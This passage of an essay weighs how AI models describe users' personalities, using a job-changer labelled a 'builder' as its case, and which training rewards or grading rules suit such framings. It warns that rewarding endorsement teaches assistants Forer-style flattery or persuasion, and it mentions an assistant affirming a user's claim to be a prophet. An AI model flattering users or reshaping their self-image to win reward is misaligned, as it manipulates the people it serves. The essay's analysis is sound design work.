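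Here the framing changes the person who judges it. After six months as a "builder", the job-changer may have turned down the maintenance job, found friends who also start companies and come to dislike routine. The description now fits, and their endorsement is sincere. If the assistant had said "caretaker" and they had taken the job, that description might have fitted just as well. Whether this is a problem depends on what one thinks of self-fulfilling descriptions. Parents use them on children all the time, and the tidy fifth-graders do not seem to have been harmed by such a description.

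The feeling of insight is also a poor guide. Osler borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that the pleasure of suddenly feeling they understand something tends to stop people from inquiring further, whether or not they do understand it. She applies it to the tidy numbers from fitness trackers. A label that seems to explain three job changes at once could have the same effect, and the user might remember that moment of clarity long after forgetting the evidence.

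How to calculate the reward is a problem in itself. Take two framings, again with invented figures:

| Framing | Endorsed by users who heard it | Endorsed by users who didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You sometimes doubt your decisions" | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| "You are a builder" | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

If the developer rewards the first column, assistants will learn to produce statements that fit everybody, as Forer's horoscope sketch did. If it rewards the difference, they will learn to produce whatever changes people's self-descriptions the most. This rewards persuasion, so the comparison with a withheld group is a dangerous training target, even though researchers need it to measure an effect. A high number in either column does not show that the framing is true.

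A developer could ask other people, such as a former colleague who might know whether "builder" suits the job-changer, but few users would want their assistant to write to their colleagues. It could also ask users to give the best case against the framing, on the theory that someone who can do so has thought about it and hasn't just absorbed it. Or it could let people decide before the conversation starts, with a setting such as "Don't tell me what kind of person I am unless I ask." Mowshowitz notes that users can already explicitly override some of the Model Spec's defaults. With a setting, people would at least choose before hearing the label. Most people never open the settings, though, so nearly everyone would still get the default.

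### Grading every claim by its support

Another rule would penalize the assistant for asserting anything about the user more strongly than the conversation supports, even if the user said it first. It would penalize "You are a builder" after one sentence, and also "CONFIRMED" in answer to a user who claims to be a prophet, which a penalty on new labels would miss. It would allow "You see things through" because the two bankruptcies support it. Origin would still matter, but only as one consideration, since users usually know more about their own lives than the assistant does.

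It handles all four of the job-changer's cases and seems the most promising of the rules here. Graders would find it harder to apply than counting labels, because they would have to judge how much support a claim needs, and Moore and colleagues' raters couldn't even agree on what counted as a grand claim. An overly cautious grader might also push assistants to say nothing about the user at all, which would be safe but not very useful.

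The rule works poorly when the user isn't making a claim that needs support. Someone who writes "I'm gay" or "I'm a Christian" is not asking the assistant to weigh the evidence, and it would be insulting to do so. Moran's point applies to what a person values, intends or commits to, and their word should normally be enough. Suppose the job-changer really had walked out of all three jobs and now writes, "I'm someone who stays." As a report, this is false, and a grader looking for evidence would mark down any reply that went along with it. But the job-changer may be making a resolution, in which case the assistant would do better to ask what would help them stay this time than to bring up the jobs they left.
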